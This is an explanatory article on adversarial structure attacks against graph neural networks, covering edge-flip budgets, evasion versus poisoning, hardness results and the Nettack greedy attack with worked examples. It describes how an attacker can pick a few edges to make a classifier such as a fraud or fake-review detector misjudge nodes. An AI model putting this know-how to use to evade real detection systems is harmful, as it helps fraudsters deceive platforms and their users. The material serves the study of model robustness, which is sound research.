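# Adversarial attacks that add or remove edges in graph neural networks under an L0 budget

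## Graph neural networks and what an attacker can change

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that consists of objects and the links between them, such as papers that cite one another or people who are friends. It classifies an object partly from the object's own attributes and partly from those of the objects around it. That dependence on neighbours gives an attacker an opening that an ordinary classifier lacks: adding or removing a few links can change the model's answer about an object whose own attributes stay exactly as they were. An L0 budget is a cap on how many links the attacker may change. (The L0 norm of a matrix is its number of non-zero entries.)

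### The graph as two matrices

A graph consists of nodes, which represent objects, and edges, which represent the links between them. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and the task is to predict each paper's topic. The input consists of two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every paper, with $A_{uv}=1$ if a citation connects papers $u$ and $v$, and $A_{uv}=0$ otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for every paper and a column for every word in a vocabulary, with a 1 wherever the paper contains the word.

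Citations have a direction, but *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) treats them as undirected edges. The first attack papers also used undirected graphs. The adjacency matrix $A$ is then symmetric, so one *edge flip* (adding an absent edge or deleting an existing one) changes two entries, $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$. Almost all entries of $A$ are zero. Cora, the citation network used most often in this literature, has 2,708 papers and 5,429 edges out of about 3.7 million possible edges, so nearly all the flips available to an attacker are additions.

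### Classifying nodes from a few labels

In node classification, the model receives one graph in which a few nodes carry labels, and it predicts the labels of the rest. On the Cora citation graph, Kipf and Welling used 20 labelled papers for each of the seven topics, which makes 140 papers, or about 5% of the total. They measured accuracy on 1,000 of the others. Training also used the words and citations of every paper, including those whose topics the model would later predict. Researchers call this setting transductive, and it affects when an attack can take place.

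The model that Kipf and Welling proposed, the graph convolutional network (GCN), remains a standard victim in attack research. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers per node, starting from the word features, $H^{(0)}=X$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a *self-loop* added to every node, so that a paper's own words count alongside its neighbours'. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ has entries $\tilde d_u$, each equal to the number of neighbours of $u$ plus one for the self-loop.

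Most papers abbreviate $\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$ to $\hat A$. Its entry is $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$ for two linked nodes and zero for unlinked ones, so a link counts for less when either end has many links. In a citation graph, a paper with three neighbours has $\tilde d_u = 4$, so its own features get weight 1/4. A neighbour with no other links has $\tilde d_v = 2$ and gets weight $1/\sqrt{8}$, about 0.35. A neighbouring survey with 99 links gets $1/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.05. Kipf and Welling added the self-loops before normalising because normalising first gives a matrix with eigenvalues as large as 2, and multiplying by it in every layer can make the values explode or vanish.

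A new edge adds a term to the sum and, because of the normalisation, also changes the weights on the existing terms. If the paper with three neighbours gains a fourth, $\tilde d_u$ rises from 4 to 5, the weight on its own words falls from 0.25 to 0.20, and the weight on each old neighbour shrinks by about 10%.

The usual GCN has two layers:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right).$$

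The softmax function turns each row into probabilities, so $Z_{vc}$ is the model's predicted probability that paper $v$ has topic $c$. Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ to raise the probability of the correct topic for the labelled papers.

### Receptive field, homophily and margin

Each layer moves information one step along the edges. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) defines a node's *receptive field* as the smallest set of nodes needed to compute its output. For a two-layer network, that set is the node, its neighbours and their neighbours. The receptive field can grow quickly with depth. If no node has more than $K$ neighbours, it contains at most $1 + K + \dots + K^L$ nodes after $L$ layers (*Training Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks with Random Walk Sampling*, 2023). With $K=10$, the maximum is 111 nodes for two layers and 1,111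 for three. As long as the trained weights stay fixed, adding or removing an edge between two nodes outside the receptive field does not change the node's prediction.

Mixing in the neighbours' words helps when neighbours tend to share a topic. This tendency is called *homophily*, and the opposite, a tendency for edges to join different classes, is *heterophily*. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) measures homophily with the edge homophily ratio, the fraction of edges whose two ends have the same label. A ratio near 1 means strong homophily, and a ratio near 0 means strong heterophily. Comparisons across datasets need care because the ratio expected by chance depends on the number of classes. If edges were placed at random, about 14% would join nodes of the same class with seven equally large classes, and 50% with two. Most attack research uses citation networks, which are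 homophilous, though Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) also tested on two heterophilous networks of Wikipedia pages in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*.

The *classification margin* measures how far a prediction is from being wrong. For a node $v$ with correct class $y$, Ngo and colleagues write it as

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \neq y} g(v)_c,$$

where $g(v)_c$ is the model's score for class $c$. If a GCN gives a paper probability 0.6 for its true topic, 0.3 for the runner-up and 0.1 for a third, the margin is 0.3. A negative margin means that the model has misclassified the node, so an attacker who wants an error is trying to push the margin below zero.

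### Adversarial examples, from images to graphs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported such inputs for image classifiers and described them as indistinguishable from regular examples. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier labelled it a gibbon. Each pixel value changed by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

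Their explanation matters here because graphs differ from images on this point. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight of average size $m$ and adds the results. An attacker who shifts every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction hurts the model, moves the total by $\epsilon m n$. With hundreds of thousands of pixels, many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output.

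A citation is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change every pair of papers by a hundredth, as they could with the pixels of a photograph. They have to add or remove a few whole edges instead, so the natural limit is the number of edges changed. Slight changes are also harder to judge in a graph. A person can see that an altered photograph still shows a panda, but can't look over thousands of nodes and confirm that a paper still belongs to its topic. The number of flips is used in place of that check, but Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, judged it "definitely not enough" as a measure of whether a change is imperceptible.

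Before anyone had run the experiments, it was unclear whether edges would be a weakness. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) explains that using many nodes jointly might make a prediction more robust than using a single input, but might also let one altered node affect many others.

### The attacker's options

The input is the pair $(A, X)$, and an attacker can change either part. A structure attack flips edges, and a feature attack changes entries of $X$, such as the words in a paper. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) survey more than 200 architectures in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* and write them in one form that separates where information moves from what information moves. In a GCN, edge flips alter $\hat A$, which determines where information moves, while feature changes alter the information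 itself. Jin and colleagues list a further option, injecting fake nodes and linking them to real ones.

Attacks also differ in when the graph changes. In an *evasion* attack, the attacker changes the graph after training, so the model's weights stay the same. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, which also changes the weights. Poisoning is harder to compute because the attacker has to anticipate how each flip will affect training. Zügner and colleagues argued that poisoning is still the realistic case for transductive node classification, where the nodes to classify are already present during training and a changed graph calls for a retrained model. Their argument is weaker for a service that classifies nodes every day but trains its model only occasionally, since changing the graph between training runs is evasion. Ngo and colleagues test both kinds of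 attack.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights, the training data and the labels. Few real attackers have this much access, but assuming it helps show how much damage an attack could do. A *gray-box* attacker has the training data and labels but not the weights, and so trains a stand-in, or *surrogate model*, and chooses flips that fool it in the hope that they also fool the real model. A *black-box* attacker has neither weights nor labels and can at most query the model and observe its outputs. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) divides black-box access further, according to whether a query returns confidence scores or only the predicted label, and whether the attacker can query the nodes under attack. Papers define these settings slightly differently, so an attack that one paper calls black-box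 may assume more access than an attack that another paper calls black-box.

Finally, attacks differ in their goal. A *targeted* attack is directed at one node or a small set of nodes, and the attacker may flip the target's own edges or only those of other nodes. An *untargeted* attack is meant to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

Research on adversarial attacks against graph neural networks dates from 2018. A 2017 study had injected noise into a graph of internet domain-name queries and measured the effect on clustering, but it had no principled way of choosing the changes. Zügner and colleagues then presented what they called the first study of adversarial attacks on attributed graphs, whose nodes carry features. Within months, Dai and colleagues published a paper that uses reinforcement learning to choose which edges to change.

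Both papers give practical examples. Dai and colleagues describe a credit model that rates people partly by whom they know, which a criminal could mislead by connecting with high-credit users on a social network. Zügner and colleagues mention fake friendships and a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change how another is classified.

Online reviews are a current example, with accounts and products as nodes and each review as an edge. Amazon uses deep graph neural networks to help find groups of bad actors, and blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024. Brokers sell fake reviews, and Amazon has taken legal action against 115 brokers over two years. Each added edge costs the seller money and brings some risk of detection, which is roughly what a budget on edge flips is meant to represent. Sellers can easily buy new reviews, but deleting an honest customer's review is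 much harder. Buying reviews in bulk is cruder than the attacks in the research literature, where the attacker computes which few edges will do the most damage.

### The datasets

Five graphs recur in the experiments. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are citation networks whose nodes are papers with word features. Cora and Citeseer are small, and nearly every attack paper uses at least one of them. PubMed is several times larger. PolBlogs records links between American political blogs around the 2004 election, and its nodes have no features, so a model can use only the edges. The largest graph, ogbn-arxiv, covers computer science papers on arXiv. It is part of *Open Graph Benchmark*, a collection that Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020) assembled because the older graphs were too small.

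| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features per node | Average neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 4.0 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 2.8 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 4.5 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 2 | none | 27.4 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 128 | 13.8 |

The last column is the average number of neighbours per node, calculated as twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, ignoring direction. A budget of five flips is more than the average for Cora but less than a fifth of the average for PolBlogs.

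Graph sizes vary between papers that use the same dataset name. Zügner and colleagues keep only the largest connected component of each graph, which cuts Citeseer to 2,110 nodes, and they use a variant of Cora called Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. The copy of Cora that Jin and colleagues attack has 5,069 edges, so a budget of 5% of the edges allows 253 flips on that copy, compared with 271 on the graph in the table.

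The small graphs also have a less visible flaw. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that the features of 42% of Cora's nodes and 62% of Citeseer's leak information about their labels.

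## The edge budget as a constrained optimisation problem

An attacker with a budget of five flips can add or remove up to five edges, and must choose which ones. Researchers write this choice as a constrained optimisation problem of finding the changes that most damage the model's predictions within that budget.

### Counting flips

Let $P$ be a matrix of the same size as the adjacency matrix $A$, with $P_{uv}=1$ if the attacker flips the pair $(u,v)$ and $P_{uv}=0$ otherwise. The changed graph is $A' = A \oplus P$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive or, applied entry by entry. Where $P_{uv}=1$, a 0 in $A$ becomes a 1 (an added edge) and a 1 becomes a 0 (a deleted edge). In ordinary arithmetic,

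$$A'_{uv} = A_{uv} + (1 - 2A_{uv})\,P_{uv}.$$

The factor $1-2A_{uv}$ is $+1$ for an absent edge and $-1$ for a present one. For an undirected graph, $P$ is symmetric, and its diagonal is zero because the attacker cannot flip self-loops.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, use this notation to state the fixed-budget problem for evasion. For an undirected graph, the problem is

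$$\max_{P}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A \oplus P,\, X)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{u<v} P_{uv} \le \Delta, \quad P_{uv}\in\{0,1\}.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the trained model with fixed weights $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the predictions get worse. The sum runs over $u<v$ so that each pair counts once.

Many papers write the budget as an L0 norm, which counts changed entries in the adjacency matrix. Each flip in an undirected graph changes two entries, so $\Delta$ flips change $2\Delta$. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) therefore write the limit as $\|A'-A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$ in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, write the limit as $\Delta$ but note in brackets that it is actually $2\Delta$. The difference matters when comparing results because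 5% of Cora's edges is 271 flips, or 542 changed entries.

The L1 norm, which adds up absolute values, equals the L0 norm here because every non-zero entry of $A'-A$ is $1$ or $-1$. If an attacker adds one edge and deletes another, the difference has two entries of $+1$ and two of $-1$, and both norms equal 4. The norms differ once entries can be fractions, since an entry of 0.3 adds 1 to the L0 norm but only 0.3 to the L1 norm. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) avoids counting each edge twice by listing each pair of nodes once, in a vector of $N(N-1)/2$ zeros and ones whose sum may not exceed the budget.

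### The number of possible attacks

Cora's 2,708 nodes form $2708 \times 2707 / 2 = 3{,}665{,}278$ pairs, and each pair is a possible flip. An attacker with a budget of one can try them all. With a budget of five there are about $5.5 \times 10^{30}$ sets to try, and a computer that tested a billion sets per second would need about 175 trillion years.

Restricting the attacker to edges of the target itself still leaves 2,707 possible flips and about $1.2\times10^{15}$ sets of five. The same computer could test these sets in two weeks, but it would have to repeat the search for each new target.

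### One target or many

For a single target node $t$ with correct class $y$, Zügner and colleagues maximise

$$\max_{c \ne y} \ln Z_{tc} - \ln Z_{ty},$$

where $Z_{tc}$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. This is the classification margin with its sign reversed and with logarithms of the probabilities in place of the probabilities. It is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the target.

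An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across the graph has one shared budget for many nodes. The natural objective is the number of misclassified nodes, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Attackers therefore maximise a smooth substitute, and the choice of substitute affects how they use the budget. The usual one is cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln Z_{vy}$ over the attacked nodes. If an attack lowers the probability of a misclassified node's correct class from 0.1 to 0.01, the node's cross-entropy rises by 2.3, but the number of errors stays the same. Lowering that probability from 0.55 to 0.45 for another node in a two-class problem creates a new error but adds only 0.2.

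On PubMed, with a budget of 1% of the edges, Geisler and colleagues found that an attack based on cross-entropy used much of the budget on nodes that the model already misclassified. They argued that the loss should ignore these nodes and favour those with small positive margins. They also proved that a greedy attack with such a loss causes as many misclassifications as the budget allows, provided that the receptive fields of the attacked nodes do not overlap and that the number of edge flips needed to misclassify a node depends only on its margin and grows with it. The first assumption is plausible for a small budget on a very large graph. The second is a simplification, because nodes with equal margins can have very different numbers of neighbours.

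### Limits on where the flips fall

A single cap on the total is a *global budget*. It allows an attacker on Cora with 271 flips to spend all of them on one paper, though the average paper has four neighbours. A *local budget* caps the flips that touch any one node. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, combine the two. Their attacker may produce any graph that meets three conditions:

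1. Every flipped pair belongs to a given set $F$ of "fragile" edges.
2. The total number of flips is at most $\Delta$.
3. For every node, the number of flips touching it is at most $\delta$.

Their graphs are directed, so the third condition counts only edges that point into the node. In an undirected graph, each flip counts against the local budgets of both endpoints. With $\Delta=271$ and $\delta=2$, the attacker on Cora would have to spread the flips over at least 271 papers. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) lets the local budget vary from node to node.

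The set $F$ defines which edges the attacker can add or delete. If $F$ contains only the existing edges, the attacker can delete but not add, which cuts Cora's possible flips from 3.7 million to 5,429. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) uses this restriction for node classification because the set of graphs is too large to optimise over when additions are allowed. Deletion can also only shrink the target's receptive field, so nodes outside the original field can be ignored. If $F$ contains only absent edges, the attacker can add but not delete, which is closer to a seller buying fake reviews.

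Zügner and colleagues instead limit which nodes the attacker controls. Every flipped edge must have at least one end in a set $\mathcal{A}$ of attacker nodes. They call the attack direct if $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the target, and an influencer attack if the target is outside $\mathcal{A}$. With five attacker nodes on Cora, there are 13,525 possible flips. This rule still lets an attacker node add or remove its own edge to the target, so an influence attack in the strict sense, which leaves all the target's edges unchanged, must also forbid those flips.

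The words "local" and "global" have a second use that is easy to confuse with the first. Geisler and colleagues call an attack local if it has one target and global if it has many, whatever the form of the budget. They set both kinds of budget relative to the graph, as a fraction $\epsilon$ of the target's degree (its number of neighbours) in a local attack and of all edges in a global one. Authors differ a good deal in what they allow:

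| Source | Limit | Flips on Cora |
|---|---|---|
| Zügner and colleagues, one target | degree + 2 | 6 for a paper with four neighbours |
| Geisler and colleagues, one target | 25%, 50% or 100% of degree | 1, 2 or 4 for the same paper |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues, one target | up to 200% of degree | up to 8 for the same paper |
| Zügner and Günnemann, many targets | 1%, 5% or 10% of edges | 54, 271 or 542 |
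| Mujkanovic and colleagues, many targets | up to 15% of edges | up to 814 |

The last column gives the number of flips each rule allows on the Cora graph, which has 5,429 edges. A budget equal to the target's degree lets the attacker replace half of the target's neighbours or delete all of them, so "small" in this literature usually means small relative to the whole graph.

### When the model trains on the changed graph

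In a poisoning attack the weights depend on the flips, because the model trains on the changed graph. The problem then has two levels:

$$\max_{P}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A \oplus P, X)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A \oplus P, X)\big),$$

with the same budget on $P$ as before. The lower level is ordinary training, which finds the weights that best fit the labelled nodes of the changed graph. At the upper level the attacker chooses that graph, taking the result of training into account. Evasion is the simpler case in which $\theta^*$ comes from the original graph and stays put. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023) states both problems side by side with the same perturbation matrix.

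Each candidate takes far more computation to test in the poisoning problem, because the second level requires training the model again. Checking every single-edge flip on Cora takes 3.7 million runs of a trained model in the evasion problem and 3.7 million training runs in the poisoning problem.

The attacker also cannot compute the upper-level objective, the error on the unlabelled nodes, because they do not have those labels. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes. One is the loss on the labelled training nodes, on the reasoning that a model with high training error will probably do badly elsewhere too. The other is self-training, in which the attacker trains a model on the known labels, treats its predictions for the remaining nodes as correct, and maximises the loss on those nodes. With 5% of edges changed, self-training had the better average rank across three datasets and three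 victim models, though the training loss did better in some cases.

Their experiments also show how much the lower level can matter. They changed 25% of the edges of Cora-ML. A model with weights trained on the clean graph classified 83% of nodes correctly on the changed graph, against 85% on the original. Weights trained on the changed graph gave an accuracy of only about one half, even on the original graph, so nearly all the damage came through training. Because they designed these flips for poisoning, the 83% doesn't show what an evasion attack of the same size could do.

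Xu and colleagues use a different two-level problem, in which the model refits its weights to worsen the attacker's objective as much as possible, rather than simply to minimise its training loss. The two levels optimise the same quantity in opposite directions, and the attacker chooses edge flips in anticipation of the refitting.

### The smallest successful attack

The fixed-budget problem has a natural reverse. Instead of asking how much damage $\Delta$ flips can do, one can ask how few flips change the prediction. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, define the robustness of a target $t$ as

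$$\rho_t = \min_P \sum_{u<v} P_{uv} \quad \text{subject to} \quad M_t(A \oplus P) < 0,$$

where $M_t$ is the classification margin. In their version the attacker flips only the target's own edges. The number of flips has moved from the constraint to the objective, and the margin has moved the other way.

Suppose the lowest margin an attacker can reach for a node is 0.30 with no flips, 0.12 with one, −0.05 with two and −0.20 with three. The node's robustness is 2, the fewest flips that make the margin negative. An attack with a fixed budget of one fails, and an attack with a fixed budget of three succeeds but makes one more change than it needs. Zhang and colleagues object to fixed budgets because nodes differ in how many flips they can withstand, so any single budget is too small for some nodes and larger than necessary for others.

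A larger budget never raises the lowest reachable margin, so one could find $\rho_t$ by solving the fixed-budget problem exactly for increasing budgets. Zhang and colleagues considered this too slow in practice, and their algorithm, MiBTack, instead adjusts the budget up and down as it searches. Lu and colleagues define the *robustness radius* as the largest budget at which no attack succeeds, which equals $\rho_t - 1$ if both definitions allow the same flips.

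A fixed budget gives one accuracy figure for a whole model, which makes models easy to compare. The minimum number of edge changes, $\rho_t$, gives a figure for each node, so a researcher can study which nodes are fragile and why. An approximate search gives only an upper bound on $\rho_t$, since it may miss a smaller set of changes that succeeds.

### Why the problem is hard

The problem is discrete because an edge is either present or absent. The average of two permitted graphs usually contains edges with weight one half, which are not permitted.

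Flips also interact, so an attacker cannot score each one separately and take the best five. Suppose two papers $x$ and $y$ lie far outside the receptive field of a target $t$ in a two-layer GCN. Adding the edge $x$–$y$ alone does not change the prediction for $t$. Adding $t$–$x$ alone brings in the words of $x$, and adding both edges brings in the words of $y$ as well. The normalisation in a GCN also makes flips interact, because each new neighbour shrinks the weights of all the others.

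Allowing fractional edges would remove the discreteness and make the set of permitted matrices convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The loss would still be a non-convex function of $P$, so a method that climbs steadily uphill can stop at a local maximum far below the global one. In the minimum-budget form, the non-convex function appears in the constraint, which Zhang and colleagues regard as even harder.

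Lu and colleagues state that deciding whether a successful attack exists within a budget is NP-complete, even for one fixed network and very simple kinds of change. Running the model is a quick way to check a proposed set of flips, but no known algorithm finds such a set, or rules one out, in a reasonable time on every graph. This is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that attacking a particular paper in Cora is hard, and it isn't hard when the budget is one.

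Bojchevski and Günnemann study models that first compute class scores for each node from its own features and then average the scores over the graph. The weights in this average are the probabilities with which a random walk from the target visits each node (personalised PageRank), so the target's margin is a linear function of those probabilities. With local budgets alone, Bojchevski and Günnemann can find the worst possible attack exactly in polynomial time.

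The attacker tries to maximise the reward that a random walker collects on the graph. Each node $i$ has a reward $r_i$, which is high if its scores favour the wrong class. Let $x_i$ be the total reward that a walker starting from $i$ can expect, with later steps counting for less. The algorithm solves a system of linear equations for all the $x_i$, then compares the $x$ of each node's possible neighbours with the average $x$ of its current neighbours. Adding an edge to a node above the average helps the attacker, as does deleting an edge to a node below it. The algorithm makes the best flips at each node, up to that node's local budget, and repeats until nothing changes. Flips at one node do not use up another node's budget, so the best flips for every node can be made together. These flips are the same whichever node is the target, so one run for each pair of classes covers the whole graph.

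A global budget breaks this, because each flip at one node leaves one fewer for the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the problem becomes NP-hard and also W[1]-hard in the budget $\Delta$. For any fixed $\Delta$, trying every set of flips takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of nodes, but with an exponent of about $2\Delta$. W[1]-hardness means that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm has a polynomial running time whose exponent is independent of $\Delta$. They also prove that the problem has no fully polynomial approximation scheme, a method that gets within any chosen relative error $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time polynomial in the input size and $1/\varepsilon$.

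Practical attacks are therefore approximations. A successful attack proves that a prediction can change within the budget, but a failed one may have missed the right flips, so Geisler and colleagues describe the accuracy that remains after their attacks as an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

### A test on the degree distribution

The constraints so far limit how many edges change and where. Zügner and colleagues argued that limiting the number of changes might not be enough to keep an attack unnoticed, especially if the budget has to be large. Their attack, Nettack, therefore also has to preserve the graph's degree distribution. In many real networks this distribution is close to a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $d$ is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$, so many nodes have few edges and a few have very many.

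The test first estimates the exponent. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the list of all degrees of at least $d_{\min}$, then

$$\alpha \approx 1 + |\mathcal{D}| \left[\sum_{d_i\in\mathcal{D}} \ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1}.$$

For the degrees 2, 2, 3 and 5 with $d_{\min}=2$, the estimated exponent is about 2.6. Changing the 5 to a 10 lowers it to about 2.3, since a longer tail means a smaller exponent.

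Nettack makes this estimate for the original graph, for the changed graph and for the two lists of degrees combined. In each case it computes the log-likelihood $l$, which measures how well the fitted power law accounts for the degrees. The test statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2\big[\,l(\mathcal{D}_{\text{original}}) + l(\mathcal{D}_{\text{changed}}) - l(\mathcal{D}_{\text{combined}})\,\big].$$

If one power law fits both lists as well as two separate ones do, $\Lambda$ is close to zero. Nettack permits a flip only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004.

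The threshold of 0.004 is deliberately strict. For two large independent samples from the same power law, $\Lambda$ would exceed it about 95% of the time, whereas a conventional test at the 5% level uses a threshold of 3.84. Zügner and colleagues reasoned that someone looking for tampering would rather have many false alarms than miss a real attack. But the 95% figure overstates the strictness, because the changed graph is a near copy of the original. The two lists of degrees are therefore far from independent, and $\Lambda$ starts out near zero.

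The degree test weakened Nettack only slightly. The attack still succeeded with the test, and without it the degree distribution drifted further and further from the original. Zügner and Günnemann used the same test in their poisoning attack and also forbade flips that leave a node with no edges. They compared attacks with and without the degree test on Citeseer and again found little difference. They concluded that attackers should always apply it, since it makes the changes harder to notice and barely weakens the attack.

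Mujkanovic and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same finding. They omit the degree distribution test and limit only the number of edge flips, for three reasons. The degree distribution is an arbitrary choice among the many properties that could distinguish two graphs. It describes the whole graph, and its relation to the class of any particular node is unclear. Finally, if attacks get around the test so easily, it is a weak extra defence.

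If an attacker deletes the edges $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ and adds $a$–$c$ and $b$–$d$, every node keeps its degree, so the degree test's statistic $\Lambda$ is exactly zero. Yet all four nodes have a new neighbour, possibly from another class. The test also compares the changed graph with the original, which a defender checking for tampering may not have.

Other properties could replace the degree test. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe it as the only such addition to the edge budget in the literature, but *Adversarial Attack on Hierarchical Graph Pooling Neural Networks* (2020), which concerns the classification of whole graphs, adds a second budget based on a measure called DeltaCon. DeltaCon scores how closely each pair of nodes is connected before and after the attack, and the budget limits the total change in these scores. This would detect the edge swap described above, which the degree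 test misses. However, DeltaCon still compares graphs rather than labels, so the second objection of Mujkanovic and colleagues also applies to it.

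## Choosing edges one at a time

Greedy search is the simplest way to use a budget of $\Delta$ flips. The attacker scores every allowed flip by the damage it would do on its own, makes the most damaging one, and repeats on the changed graph until the budget runs out. On Cora, an attacker who may flip only the target's own edges needs about 13,500 scores to choose five flips, whereas an exhaustive search would score $1.2\times10^{15}$ sets of five. Greedy search is not guaranteed to find the best set, because it chooses each flip without considering the flips that could follow it.

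### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues built Nettack, their attack on a single target node, around this search. The obstacle was the cost of a score. Each one requires the model's output on a slightly different graph, and in a poisoning attack it would also require a new round of training. They avoided both costs by choosing the flips on a surrogate model, a two-layer GCN without its non-linear function. Without the ReLU, the two weight matrices multiply into a single matrix $W$:

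$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A^2 X W\big).$$

Nettack trains this model once, on the original graph, and keeps $W$ fixed afterwards. The matrix $C = XW$ has a row for each node and a column for each class, and it does not depend on the edges. The softmax shifts all of a node's log-probabilities by the same amount, so it cancels when one class is compared with another. For a target $t$ with correct class $y$, the attacker therefore maximises

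$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c\neq y}\,[\hat A^2 C]_{tc} - [\hat A^2 C]_{ty}.$$

The target's class scores are a weighted sum of the rows of $C$, taken over the nodes within two steps. The weights are the target's row of $\hat A^2$, and they are the only thing that an edge flip changes. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Train the linear model on the original graph and compute $C$.
2. List the flips that touch an attacker node and pass the test on the degree distribution.
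3. For each flip on the list, compute $\mathcal{L}_s$ on the graph with that flip made.
4. Make the flip with the highest value, and return to step 2 until the budget is spent.
5. For a poisoning attack, train the real model on the changed graph.

Nettack can also change the words in a paper, in which case feature changes compete with edge flips in step 4.

Step 3 is fast because a flip disturbs very little of $\hat A^2$. For a node $i$ other than the target,

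$$[\hat A^2]_{ti} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t \tilde d_i}}\left(\frac{A_{ti}}{\tilde d_t} + \frac{A_{ti}}{\tilde d_i} + \sum_k \frac{A_{tk}A_{ki}}{\tilde d_k}\right).$$

The first two terms are the direct edge combined with the self-loop at either end. The sum covers two-step paths through a middle node $k$, with less weight on nodes of higher degree. Flipping the edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ changes only $A_{mn}$ and the two degrees $\tilde d_m$ and $\tilde d_n$, so paths through any other middle node contribute the same amount as before. Nettack therefore multiplies the old entry by $\sqrt{\tilde d_t\tilde d_i}$ to recover the bracket, subtracts the few terms that involve $m$ or $n$, adds their new values, and divides by the new square root. This takes a small number of operations that doesn't grow with the graph. A similar update keeps the degree test fast.

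For edge flips alone, the running time is proportional to $\Delta\cdot|\mathcal{A}|\cdot N\cdot h$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of attacker nodes, $N$ the number of nodes, and $h$ the number of nodes within two steps of the target. If $h$ were 40, a direct attack on Cora would update about 108,000 entries per flip, which any computer can do quickly. The running time becomes a problem when every node may be an attacker, since $|\mathcal{A}|$ then equals $N$.

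Zügner and colleagues (2018) tested the attack on 40 correctly classified targets in each of five random splits of the data, with a budget of the target's degree plus two. After retraining on the changed graph, a standard GCN with ReLU classified 1% of the targets correctly on Cora-ML, down from 90%. On PolBlogs, where the attack could change only edges, accuracy fell from 93% to 6%. Flips chosen using a linear model with fixed weights therefore still fooled a non-linear model that had been retrained. The attack also transferred to DeepWalk, which learns node representations from random walks without using features or graph convolutions. None of these models had a defence.

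### Two flips on a small graph

A small example shows where greedy search works and where it fails. Suppose there are two classes, and let each node's value be its score for the target's correct class minus its score for the other class. The target $v$ and its only neighbour $u$ both have value $+1$. Two isolated nodes, $w$ and $w'$, have value $-2$. The target's margin under the linear model is the sum of these values weighted by its row of $\hat A^2$, and the attacker wants this margin to be below zero.

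At the start $\tilde d_v = \tilde d_u = 2$, the weights on $v$ and $u$ are both 1/2, and the margin is 1. Inserting $v$–$w$ raises $\tilde d_v$ to 3. The bracket in the formula for $u$ was $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 = 1$ and becomes $\tfrac13+\tfrac12=\tfrac56$, so the weight on $u$ falls from 0.5 to $\tfrac56/\sqrt6$, or about 0.34. The weight on $w$ is also 0.34, the weight on $v$ itself is 4/9, and the margin is $0.444+0.340-2\times0.340$, which is about 0.10. The other flips follow in the same way:

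| Flips made | Margin of $v$ |
|---|---|
| none | 1.00 |
| delete $v$–$u$ | 1.00 |
| insert $u$–$w$ | 0.42 |
| insert $v$–$w$ | 0.10 |
| insert $v$–$w$, then insert $u$–$w'$ | −0.34 |
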